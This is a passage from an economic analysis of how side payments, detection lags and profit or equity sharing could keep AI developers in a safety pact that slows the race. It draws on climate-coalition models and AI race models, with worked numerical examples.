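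The two models also differ in how outsiders respond when members cut pollution. In Finus and McGinty's model, outsiders pollute the same amount regardless. In Diamantoudi and colleagues' model, each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last, so members' cuts give outsiders less reason to make their own, and outsiders pollute more. AI developers outside a pact may behave more like the outsiders in Diamantoudi and colleagues' model, since they have more reason to press ahead if their rivals' restraint makes the world safer or leaves customers unserved.

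### What climate simulations found

Climate economists have tested payments in models with estimated costs and benefits for each part of the world. One such model, STACO, has twelve regions. Finus reports in his 2008 survey that, without payments, none of its possible coalitions is stable if any region is free to join. *The Impact of Surplus Sharing on the Stability of International Climate Agreements* (Weikard, Finus and Altamirano-Cabrera, 2006) tests several rules for sharing the gains. The last column, calculated from the totals in Finus's survey, shows how much of the gap in world welfare between no cooperation and full cooperation each stable coalition closes.

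| Gains shared in proportion to | Stable coalition | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | United States, Eastern Europe, energy exporters, China | 36% |
| GDP | European Union, China | 24% |
| Nothing (equal shares) | Eastern Europe, China, India | 13% |
| Poverty (the inverse of GDP per person) | China, India | 9% |
| Population | Energy exporters, China | 6% |
| The inverse of current emissions | Brazil, with either Eastern Europe or China | 1% on average |

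The sharing rules that sound fairest do worst at producing stable coalitions. Weikard, Altamirano-Cabrera and Finus (2004) found that a stable coalition usually combines regions that can cut emissions cheaply with the regions to which the rule gives the largest claims. Rules based on need give those claims to poor regions, which makes the payments so large that rich regions prefer to stay out. Sharing by current emissions or GDP requires smaller payments from rich regions, and only these two rules produced a coalition of rich and poor regions. The equivalent for AI would be to share a pact's gains by current revenue or computing power, which would favour developers that are already ahead.

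Members can also pay each other through trade. In another version of the STACO model, every member cuts emissions by the same percentage, the median of the members' proposals, and may buy and sell allowances. Several coalitions are stable under these rules. They close 26% of the gap on average, and the best of them, the United States, the European Union, China and India, closes 38%.

These figures are much lower than the 94.5% that the best affordable coalition achieved in the six-region model. One reason may be that the rules in the table do not depend on what a region would get by leaving, so even an affordable coalition can fail under them. The models also divide the world differently, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the payment rule.

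Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus also used the six-region model to test an arrangement in which a region stays outside the treaty and pays another outsider to join. The United States, for example, could have stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol and financed China's or India's membership. According to Finus, such payments could leave every region better off. A leading AI developer could in principle do the same, continuing at full speed while paying others to slow down, but this would closely resemble paying competitors to stop competing.

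### Who would pay whom among AI developers

These models are about countries and pollution, so applying them to AI developers takes some judgement. Developers differ in at least three relevant ways: how exposed they are to a disaster, what other sources of profit they have, and how far ahead they are.

Exposure to a disaster most closely matches the stakes in Finus and McGinty's model, so it is the difference most likely to make a large pact affordable. A developer that expects to lose a lot in a disaster would pay those that expect to lose less. If the disaster would kill everyone, though, all the developers are equally exposed, and their stakes differ only in how likely they think it is and how much weight they give it. Losses from a smaller disaster would be less even. If a swarm of AI agents took over much of the internet, a company with a large cloud business would lose more than one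 that only trains models. Still, it seems unlikely that any of the six companies that signed the White House accord has close to 65% of their total stake. A government might well have more at stake than all six together, which is another argument for external funding.

A developer's other sources of profit mainly affect whether it has the cash to make side payments. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models. A long delay would take a larger share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's income, and Google and Meta could more easily compensate them. Having cash would help because a developer cannot pay others with its share of a lower risk. But the developers would still differ mostly in what a delay costs them, and in Finus and McGinty's model a difference in cost alone cannot make a larger pact affordable. A slowdown may also hurt a developer's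 other businesses. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it could lose chip sales as well as income from its own models, and might want compensation for both.

When developers differ in capability, side payments usually go to the leader. The leader gives up the most by slowing down, since its rivals may catch up while it waits. It also gains the most by leaving the pact, because it can sell a better model while the remaining members hold theirs back.

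A clear leader can be the most expensive member to keep in the pact. If a longer lead raises what L could earn alone without making the pact worth more, the other developers eventually can't afford to keep L, as happened when its outside option rose to 66. They may also disagree about who should pay. In the original example L needs 6, and either M or F could cover that alone, so each has a reason to wait for the other to pay.

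A leader that is worried enough about safety might stay in the pact without being paid. Suppose L cares more about safety, so that the full pact is worth an extra 10 to it and a pact of only M and F an extra 3. L then gets 60 by staying and 59 by leaving, so it stays without payment. The extra value is larger for the full pact because that pact also restrains L's own models, which are the most capable and probably the most dangerous. If L were even more worried, it might pay the others. Karpf observed that the company calling for a slower race was winning it, which could be good news if the company is this worried. But a leader has a reason to understate its worry if it expects to be paid, and to overstate it if it only wants to look responsible.

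All of this assumes that every developer's restraint adds to total safety. Safety may depend instead on the least careful developer, since a single dangerous model could be enough for a disaster. Caparrós and Finus (2016) study public goods for which the smallest contribution determines what everybody gets. They find that identical players need no agreement, because none gains by doing less than the others. When players differ, they need an agreement, and it fails without payments. Well-designed payments can make even an agreement that includes every player stable.

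The money would then go to whichever developer is least careful, even if it is far behind. Paying for caution would give the other developers a reason to look careless. It might still make sense to pay the leader if its model is likely to be the first one capable of causing a disaster.

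## How much a developer gains by leaving

In the examples so far, each developer's outside option was an assumed number. Researchers who model AI races derive it from more basic quantities, such as the profit from being ahead and the probability of a disaster. Their results indicate when a member would need a payment to stay and roughly how large it would have to be.

### A race with one winner

This line of work starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster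 with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

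s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if µ is at least en. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more, and take more when skill matters more than risk-taking.

If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level depends on Δ, its capability lead over the second-place team. When the leader sets its safety level at s, the second-place team can overtake it by choosing a level just over Δ lower, which gives an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than e.

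A long lead thus makes the leader more careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause. There too, the frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners. These races have a finish line, which is why the results seem to contradict the earlier finding that a clear leader can be the most expensive member to keep in a pact. A leader that only has to arrive first can spend a long lead on precautions, whereas one that continuously sells models loses revenue every month it waits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, pointed out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Today's AI market looks more like that kind of race, so a long lead is probably not enough to make a leader cheap to keep in a pact.

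Enmity has a large effect on the gain from leaving. As an illustration, suppose three teams that don't know their capabilities agree on full safety, and one leaves while the other two keep their promise. With µ = 1, the formulas give:

| Enmity | Payoff of each if all stay | Leaver's best safety level | Leaver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.69 | 0.437 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.92 | 0.674 |
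| 1/3 | 0.778 | 1 | 0.778 |

Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes more than 90% of the gain from leaving, and the gain disappears when enmity falls to one-third. Since the teams are identical, they cannot solve the problem by paying each other. An external funder would need to pay at least 0.31 when enmity is 1, but only 0.02 when it is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects, and a later version of their model adds a windfall clause. Any of these might cost less than paying the teams to ignore their enmity.

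### Leaving out of fear

A developer may also leave because it expects another developer to leave. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) analyses a race in which the first developer to deploy a very powerful AI takes nearly the whole prize, but a disaster hits both developers equally. As an illustration, suppose the prize is worth 20, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each developer 100. The developer that deploys first expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14. The other expects −20, because it gets no prize and suffers the same disaster. Both would therefore rather be first, even though the first developer also expects a loss.

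A worse disaster does not change this. If the loss is 1,000, the payoffs are −194 and −200, so being first is still better by 6. Tan calls the cases in which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and proves that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly reports that, above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

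The cost of the disaster cancels out because Tan assumes that if one developer waits, the other deploys. In a pact that holds, nobody deploys. If each member gets 0, that is better than the −14 from deploying first, so a member that trusts the others stays without payment. A member that sees a 70% chance of its rival deploying anyway expects −14 from waiting too, and above that chance it will deploy first. When the disaster costs 1,000, this threshold rises to 97%. The size of the disaster therefore matters once restraint is possible. This fits an earlier result that Tan describes, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

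Money is an inefficient way to address this kind of fear. Suppose the member thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will deploy. Waiting is then worth −16, which is 2 less than deploying. But if the payment stops when the pact breaks down, the member has only a 20% chance of receiving it, so it would need a promise of 10 to make up the difference. Better evidence about the rival's plans could also persuade the member to wait, at a lower cost.

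A developer that considers itself safer than its rivals is harder to reassure. Tan calls its extra reason to go first the "saviour premium", and finds this kind of argument in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. If the developer puts its rival's chance of causing a disaster at 30% rather than 20%, it loses 30 instead of 20 by being second, and it will deploy first once its doubt exceeds 47%. The developers most worried about safety may therefore be the quickest to leave a pact they don't trust. Tan also considers sharing the prize with the runner-up, which would reduce the loss from coming second.

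### Racing and pacing when safety research can catch up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a response by two economists to Amodei's September essay, models AI development without a finish line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing, and the level it has reached is the safety threshold. There is no risk while neither firm's capability is above this threshold. Once either firm's is, both firms face a hazard, a chance of disaster at each moment, which stays the same or rises as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

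Before a disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α larger than β. The firms care only about profit and discount future profit at rate r. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm a disaster does to everyone else.

What the firms do depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk. There are three regions:

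- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which firms react only to the current state has two level firms pacing along the threshold forever.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The cutoffs compare the hazard avoided by slowing down with the net profit given up. When both firms slow from racing to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids a loss of (1 − g)β from its rival's progress. Pacing is better for both if the hazard they avoid is larger than the difference between these amounts. A firm that slows down alone gives up the full (1 − g)α, so the hazard must be higher to justify slowing. The firm must also be the leader, because slowing the second-place firm does not reduce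 the risk.

The table shows this for three hazards. It uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5) but simplifies the risk to a constant hazard above the threshold. The payoffs are expected discounted profits relative to a firm's initial rate of profit, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | One races while the other keeps pacing | Equilibria |
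|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 for the racer | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 for the racer | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 for the racer | Pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no transfers, so any conclusion about payments has to be inferred from it. At a hazard of 1.2, a firm that leaves gets 0.370 instead of 0.400 even if its rival keeps pacing, so it doesn't need to be paid to stay.

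At a hazard of 0.7, a firm would gain 0.055 by racing if its rival kept pacing. Payments between the two identical firms can't remove this temptation, because their outside options add up to 0.909 and a pact between them is worth only 0.8. But if the rival responds by racing, the firm that left gets only 0.370 and is worse off than if it had stayed. The rival's threat to race is credible, unlike M and F's threat against L in the three-developer example, because racing is the best response to a firm that races. The firms therefore face a coordination problem. Each needs to know that its rival will pace, and that its rival would notice and respond to racing.

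At 0.3, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. They have no joint gain from pacing to divide, so outside funders have to pay them to pace. Each firm needs at least 0.035, about 9% of what it earns by pacing, and as much as 0.156 if its rival would keep pacing after it left the pact. The payments might still be worthwhile for the public.

A funder could also pay for safety research. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. If safety research moved at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in this example would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. Only the coordination problem would then remain at a hazard of 0.3, and the firms would pace without any threat at 0.7. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances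 almost as fast as the firms can.

In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm is ahead, the follower races while the leader waits for it to catch up, provided safety is not too far behind. If safety is far behind, the leader races forever. Waiting works somewhat like a side payment to the follower, since the leader gives up its advantage in return for a safer future. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts at the safety threshold with twice its rival's capability. If it waits and the rival then keeps racing anyway, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, only 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start.

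### Hidden capability

A threat to respond if a firm leaves the pact works only if the other firm notices in time. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a member could race for months without its rivals knowing. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the other firm can't see the capability.

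If the effective hazard is too low for pacing, the lag makes no difference. If the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is. If the hazard is between these levels and stays below (1 − g)α at every distance above the threshold, pacing lasts only if the lag is no longer than a critical length. With a longer lag, the firm that leaves can build up a lead before its rival can react, and it keeps the benefit of that lead even after both are racing.

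In the simplified example with a hazard of 0.7, a firm gains by secretly racing only if the detection lag exceeds a critical value of about 0.2 units of time. With a lag of 0.5, the firm gets 0.427 by racing instead of 0.400, so each firm would need an outside payment of 0.027 to stay honest. Shortening the lag to less than 0.2 would make the payment unnecessary. The critical lag rises from 0.04 at a hazard of 0.55 to 0.61 at 0.9, so a pact needs the fastest detection when the danger is barely high enough to justify having a pact.

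Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking unreleased models. Amodei's first step might therefore reduce the payments that members must receive in a pact in the middle region.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two teams at an enmity of 1 with µ = 1 have a 50% chance of disaster if they know nothing about capabilities, and a 67% chance if they know everything. The teams choose their safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by cutting its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep adjusting, so they can punish a departure. A pact should therefore monitor its members continuously. A single comparison of their capabilities might do more harm than good.

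### Developers that the pact cannot reach

When a pact's members hold back, outsiders share in the lower risk and also earn more. In Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula, a firm's profit rises when its rival's capability falls, even if the firm changes nothing.

The Chinese makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could gain a lot of customers. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together had annual revenue of about $2 billion in August 2026, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. If a pact shifted 2% of the American companies' revenue to these three, their combined revenue would double.

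Outsiders can also undo the pact's benefits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends on the most capable firm, whether or not it belongs to the pact. An outsider far behind adds no risk at first, but once it passes the members, their restraint no longer lowers the risk.

The members' lead therefore limits how much time they can gain. Suppose they cut their pace in half while an outsider nine months behind continues at full speed. The outsider catches up after 18 months, by which time the members have made nine months of progress and delayed the frontier by nine months. If they slow down less, the outsider takes longer to catch up, but the total delay is still nine months. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two.

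Nine months may also overstate the lead, since *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives it as the upper end of how far Chinese models may fall behind. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A UK AI Security Institute study cited by The Decoder found that open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months on cybersecurity. If the lead is three months, a pact that Chinese developers ignored could delay the frontier by only three months.

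This calculation assumes that outsiders advance at the same speed whatever the members do. But some Chinese developers improve their models through distillation, training them on the outputs of a stronger model. In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that this can bring the Chinese frontier to within a few months of the American one, but not level with it. *America First*, an essay from the same summer, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on public American models, a slowdown in the United States alone might slow both countries, though its author calls this speculation. Chinese laboratories have also pioneered techniques that American ones now use, so they would presumably keep making some progress on their own.

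The essay adds that American companies could preserve their lead by releasing capabilities more slowly while continuing to develop them internally. This would leave outsiders with fewer models to copy, but it would also lengthen the lag that makes pacing hard to sustain among the members. Embedded evaluators could help because they can confirm what a member has built even if the member hasn't released it.

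Governments can also slow outsiders. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all access to computing power overseas. If its progress slowed in the same proportion, members could halve their own pace and keep their lead indefinitely. Amodei favours tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. He believes these could significantly widen America's lead over three to five years, as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

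Such restrictions reduce what an outsider can earn by racing, so they should also reduce the payment it would need to join. But they may make it less willing to negotiate. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A Chinese developer might reasonably doubt that it would be treated fairly under a pact whose leading advocate wants to widen America's lead, and it would then ask for more money or refuse to join.

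A payment to these developers would have to replace more than their current sales, which look cheap to replace. Moonshot alone raised about $7.5 billion from investors in the first eight months of 2026, and those investors expect far higher sales. Its outside option includes that growth, plus any customers it would gain because of a pact. The Chinese government may also want national developers to keep up for military reasons, and paying the companies would not change that.

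As Amodei's July statement points out, a developer can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them, so a pact would have to pay before a dangerous open-weight model came out. Stopping the payment afterwards might deter the next release, but other developers could already be building on the last one, including some that no one had considered paying.

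## Sharing profits and ownership among rivals

A fixed side payment discourages a developer from leaving the pact only if the payment stops when the developer leaves. Profit sharing between rivals must instead continue after a developer leaves, so that the developer gives its rival part of what it gains and bears part of what the rival loses.

Suppose two identical firms earn 100 each while both keep a pact. If one leaves, it earns 110 and the other earns 70. Each firm needs at least 110 to stay, but the pact earns them only 200 in total, so payments between them that end with the pact cannot keep both in. Now suppose each firm gives the other 25% of its profit, whether or not the pact survives. While both stay, each still gets 100. A firm that leaves gets 75% of 110 plus 25% of 70, which is also 100, so it gains nothing by leaving. The swap needs no outside money because, unlike the payments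 in the earlier examples, it lowers what each firm can get by leaving, here from 110 to 100.

### Fixed payments, revenue, profit and equity

Developers could share their gains in several ways, some much easier to evade than others. Suppose one firm leaves the pact. Its revenue rises by 40 and its costs by 30, so its profit rises by 10, while its rival loses 30 in revenue and saves no costs.

| Arrangement | What the leaver gains by leaving |
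|---|---|
| No payment | 10 |
| The rival pays it 10, whatever happens | 10 |
| The rival pays it 10 while it stays | 0 |
| Each firm gets 25% of the other's revenue | −7.5 |
| Each firm gets 25% of the other's profit | 0 |
| Each firm's owners hold 25% of the other's shares | 0 |

A fixed payment doesn't change the profit from racing, so it deters a firm from leaving the pact only because the firm would lose the payment. The firms don't have to audit any accounts, but they must agree on what counts as leaving. A fixed payment can also deter only one of the two firms, because if each paid the other 10 and both payments stopped when either left, the payments would cancel out.

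Sharing revenue deters a developer from leaving the pact more than sharing profit does, because the developer gives up part of its new sales before subtracting the cost of winning them. A revenue share also penalises harmless growth, such as selling more of an old model. Revenue is harder to hide than profit, but a company with several businesses could include its AI in another product and record the income there.

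OpenAI already has such an arrangement with Microsoft. It pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a source cited by Quartz (2026), and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* confirms that the payments run through 2030, up to a total cap. Particle News puts the cap at $38 billion. OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue and owe Microsoft no share of what it earned after that. If a safety pact had a similar cap, the developer that had raced most successfully would reach it first, and the payments would no longer deter it from racing.

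A profit share corresponds more closely to the gain from leaving, but a developer can race hard and still report no profit. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term computing power. A rival entitled to a quarter of the operating profit would have received about $244 million for the second quarter and nothing for the third. If the rival also had to cover a quarter of any loss, it would be helping to fund the developer's racing.

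Suppliers can absorb profit too. Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is also a part-owner. An owner that sells computing power to a developer can take its return by charging a higher price, which leaves less for anyone with a share of the developer's profit.

Equity is a claim on all future profits, so one bad quarter matters less. Its main weakness is dilution. If a developer issues 25% more shares, a rival's 25% stake falls to 20%. The rival may not mind, because the stake keeps its value if the new investors pay a fair price, but it now bears a smaller part of any harm it does to the developer. According to a post on Bubbles, for example, Microsoft recorded $5.9 billion of net gains on OpenAI over nine months, mainly because OpenAI's valuation rose faster than Microsoft's percentage fell.

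A developer planning to leave could also sell its stake in its rival first. In the example, it would then keep 75% of its extra 10, a gain of 7.5, and lose nothing when the rival's profit fell. A swap would therefore have to prohibit both selling the stake and betting against the rival's share price.

Buying a rival's newly issued shares gives it cash to spend on chips, whereas exchanging existing shares does not. Kapelko (2026) points out a similar danger in sharing data and computing power in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. If cooperation makes both developers' AI more valuable, they deploy it sooner and have less time for safety research.

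### How large the shares must be

Let g be the leaver's gain, l the rival's loss, and s the share of its profit that each firm gives the other. Leaving changes the leaver's payoff by

(1 − s)g − sl

which is zero or less when

s ≥ g/(g + l).

With g = 10 and l = 30, the required share is 25%. With g = 30 and l = 10, it is 75%, so each firm would have to own more of its rival than of itself.

At a share of 50%, each firm gets half of the two firms' total profit, so it wants whatever makes that total largest. If the required share is above 50%, leaving must raise the total, as it does by 20 in the second case. The two firms would then have no profit motive for making a pact.

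The risk of disaster can give them a reason. Suppose a departure makes a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of d to each firm. The leaver's gain falls to g − d and the rival's loss rises to l + d, so the required share becomes

s ≥ (g − d)/(g + l)

or zero if d is at least g.

| Expected disaster cost to each firm | Required share if g = 10 and l = 30 | Required share if g = 30 and l = 10 |
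|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 25% |

A disaster cost that is small compared with the firms' profits can make a large difference. An extra 5% chance of losing 200 costs a firm 10 on average, which is enough to keep the first pair in the pact without a swap. The formula leaves out the harm to everyone else, so a share that satisfies the two firms could still be too small for the public.

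The condition applies when the firms share the profits of their own businesses, or when their owners exchange shares. If the firms themselves hold each other's stock, each recovers part of what it gives up through its stake in the other. The required share is then g/l, which is 33% in the first case. In the second case, even complete ownership would not be enough.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the race comes from competition for a prize. In the paper's model, three developers choose how much computing power to put into capability research during a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but faster research makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe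 at any developer destroys the value of all three.

In the main scenario, racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff extends this to 69 months and reduces the chance to 6%. If the developers still chose their own pace but speed no longer affected who won the prize, they would take 55 months and face a 12% chance. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. In a second scenario, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, it closes 69% of the gap.

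Those percentages depend on the order in which Gan removes the two causes of racing. The other cause is that each developer counts only its own part of the danger it creates. If Gan removes that cause first, ending the contest closes only 39% of the gap in the main scenario and 20% in the second. The averages over both orders are 65% and 44%. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, so the contest's importance in the results is partly assumed.

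Gan does not model ownership, but the equations allow a rough calculation. Suppose each of the three developers gives each rival a sixth of its eventual value and keeps the other two-thirds. The contest then adds half as much as before to the incentive to speed up, and the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario falls from 75% to slightly under 49%. If each developer instead gets a third of all three companies' value, they choose the same pace as under the common rule. Equal sharing deals with both causes of racing because each developer gets a third of the total gain from its speed and bears a third of the total danger.

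### Sharing the prize with the runner-up

A pact may have to survive even when its members suspect each other of preparing to leave. Tan's timing model, in which fear of coming second can push a developer into deploying at an expected loss, also shows what happens if the runner-up receives a share of the prize. Let V be the value of the AI, I the investment that the first developer pays to deploy it, π the probability that deployment is safe, D the damage a disaster does to each developer, and S the runner-up's share. Then

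payoff of the first developer = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

payoff of the runner-up = SπV − (1 − π)D

Setting the two payoffs equal gives the preemption threshold, the value of V above which each developer would rather be first:

V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π)

The survival threshold is the value above which the first developer expects to make a profit after allowing for the risk of disaster:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

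If V is above V_P but below the other value, the developers race at an expected loss. For illustration, the table uses an investment of 1, a 0.5 probability of safe deployment and damage of 10.

| Runner-up's share | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Do developers race at an expected loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | Yes, between 2 and 12 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 | Yes, between 4 and 16 |
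| 0.40 | 10 | 20 | Yes, between 10 and 20 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 21.8 | Yes, between 20 and 21.8 |
| 0.46 | 25 | 22.2 | No |

Giving the runner-up a modest share of the prize delays the race, because the AI has to be worth more before any developer wants to be first. But it doesn't narrow the range of AI values at which developers race at a loss. A share of 0.25 widens that range from 10 to 12, because the first developer keeps less of the prize and needs a more valuable AI to break even.

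The interval closes when

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D)

which is 5/11 here, or about 45.5%. Both thresholds are then 22, which is also the value at which deployment begins to benefit the two developers taken together. Tan suggests setting the share even higher as a precaution, since a delay costs a limited amount and a disaster may not.

As the damage D increases, the required share gets closer to an equal split, reaching 49.5% when D is 100. The investment I also matters because only the first developer pays it, which is the one advantage of coming second. If the developers have already spent the money, I is effectively zero and the share has to be 50%. Today's frontier developers have already spent a great deal on chips and training, so they may be close to this case.

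For a single known prize, a smaller share can be enough. In the earlier preemption example, with a prize of 20 and a deployment cost of 10, the first developer expected −14 and the second −20. Giving the runner-up 18.75% of the prize makes both expected payoffs −17. If the prize grows to 100, the runner-up needs 43.75%. A percentage the developers agree on today could therefore become too small as AI becomes more valuable.

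Tan's runner-up gets a share of the prize but pays none of the investment. With an equity stake S, it would share the investment too. The first developer would get (1 − S)(πV − I), the runner-up would get S(πV − I), and both developers would bear the disaster. For any S below one-half, being first would be better whenever πV exceeds I, so the preemption threshold would stay at 2. In this race, a stake of 25% or even 45% would not delay deployment, whereas the same share of the prize before costs would.

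This is consistent with the ownership condition, under which 25% can be enough. That condition compares leaving a pact with staying in it when the rival also stays, whereas in Tan's race somebody always deploys. Equity can therefore help hold a pact together when its members trust each other, but it helps much less once they expect the pact to fail. A share of revenue is more useful in that situation.

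### Stakes that developers hold in 2026

Several large technology companies already own part of a rival developer. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if converted into shares, but its agreement with Anthropic limits conversion. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to a summary of Microsoft's quarterly filing (Game Industry Library, 2026).

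These stakes are one-way. Google keeps everything it earns by racing but bears only its percentage of Anthropic's losses, so the stake discourages Google from racing only if Anthropic's loss is many times larger than Google's gain.

| Holder and developer | Stake | How many times the holder's gain the developer's loss must be |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | 7.5 |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6% | 6.8 |
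| Amazon in Anthropic, if it converts all its notes | 23.6% | 4.2 |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 27% | 3.7 |

At the offer price of $83 a share, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $147 billion. If Google released a model that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Google would lose about $15 billion on its shares, but it would still gain overall if the model earned it more than that. The stake gives Anthropic no share of Google's profits, so it does not discourage Anthropic from taking Google's customers.

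Some investors own parts of several developers. Suppliers including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia agreed to buy $26 billion of new Anthropic shares, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Microsoft also has a stake in OpenAI. Large index funds, which buy shares across the whole market, hold Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

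A fund that owns equal percentages of two developers gains nothing when one takes a customer from the other. It also owns airlines, banks and many other companies that a disaster could damage, so it ought to favour restraint more than any single developer does. But the fund has little power to impose restraint. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. The shares of strategic partners such as Google and Amazon carry almost no voting rights.

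### Whether these stakes slow anyone down

Economists have mostly studied how shared ownership affects prices. Robert Reynolds and Bruce Snapp showed in 1986 that even small stakes in rivals can reduce output and raise prices when it is hard for new companies to enter a market. In 2018, José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that funds with shares in several airlines had made tickets 3% to 7% more expensive on the average American route. In 2022, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone found no such effect. The evidence on stakes that companies hold in their rivals is easier to interpret, because a company knows what it owns and can act on it directly.

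Overlapping ownership may affect research and development differently from prices. Ángel López and Xavier Vives showed in 2019 that it can increase research spending if rivals benefit enough from each other's discoveries. A company that owns part of its rivals gets back some of the value of what they copy from it. AI developers learn a lot from each other's published techniques and model outputs, so overlapping ownership might make them do more capability research rather than less.

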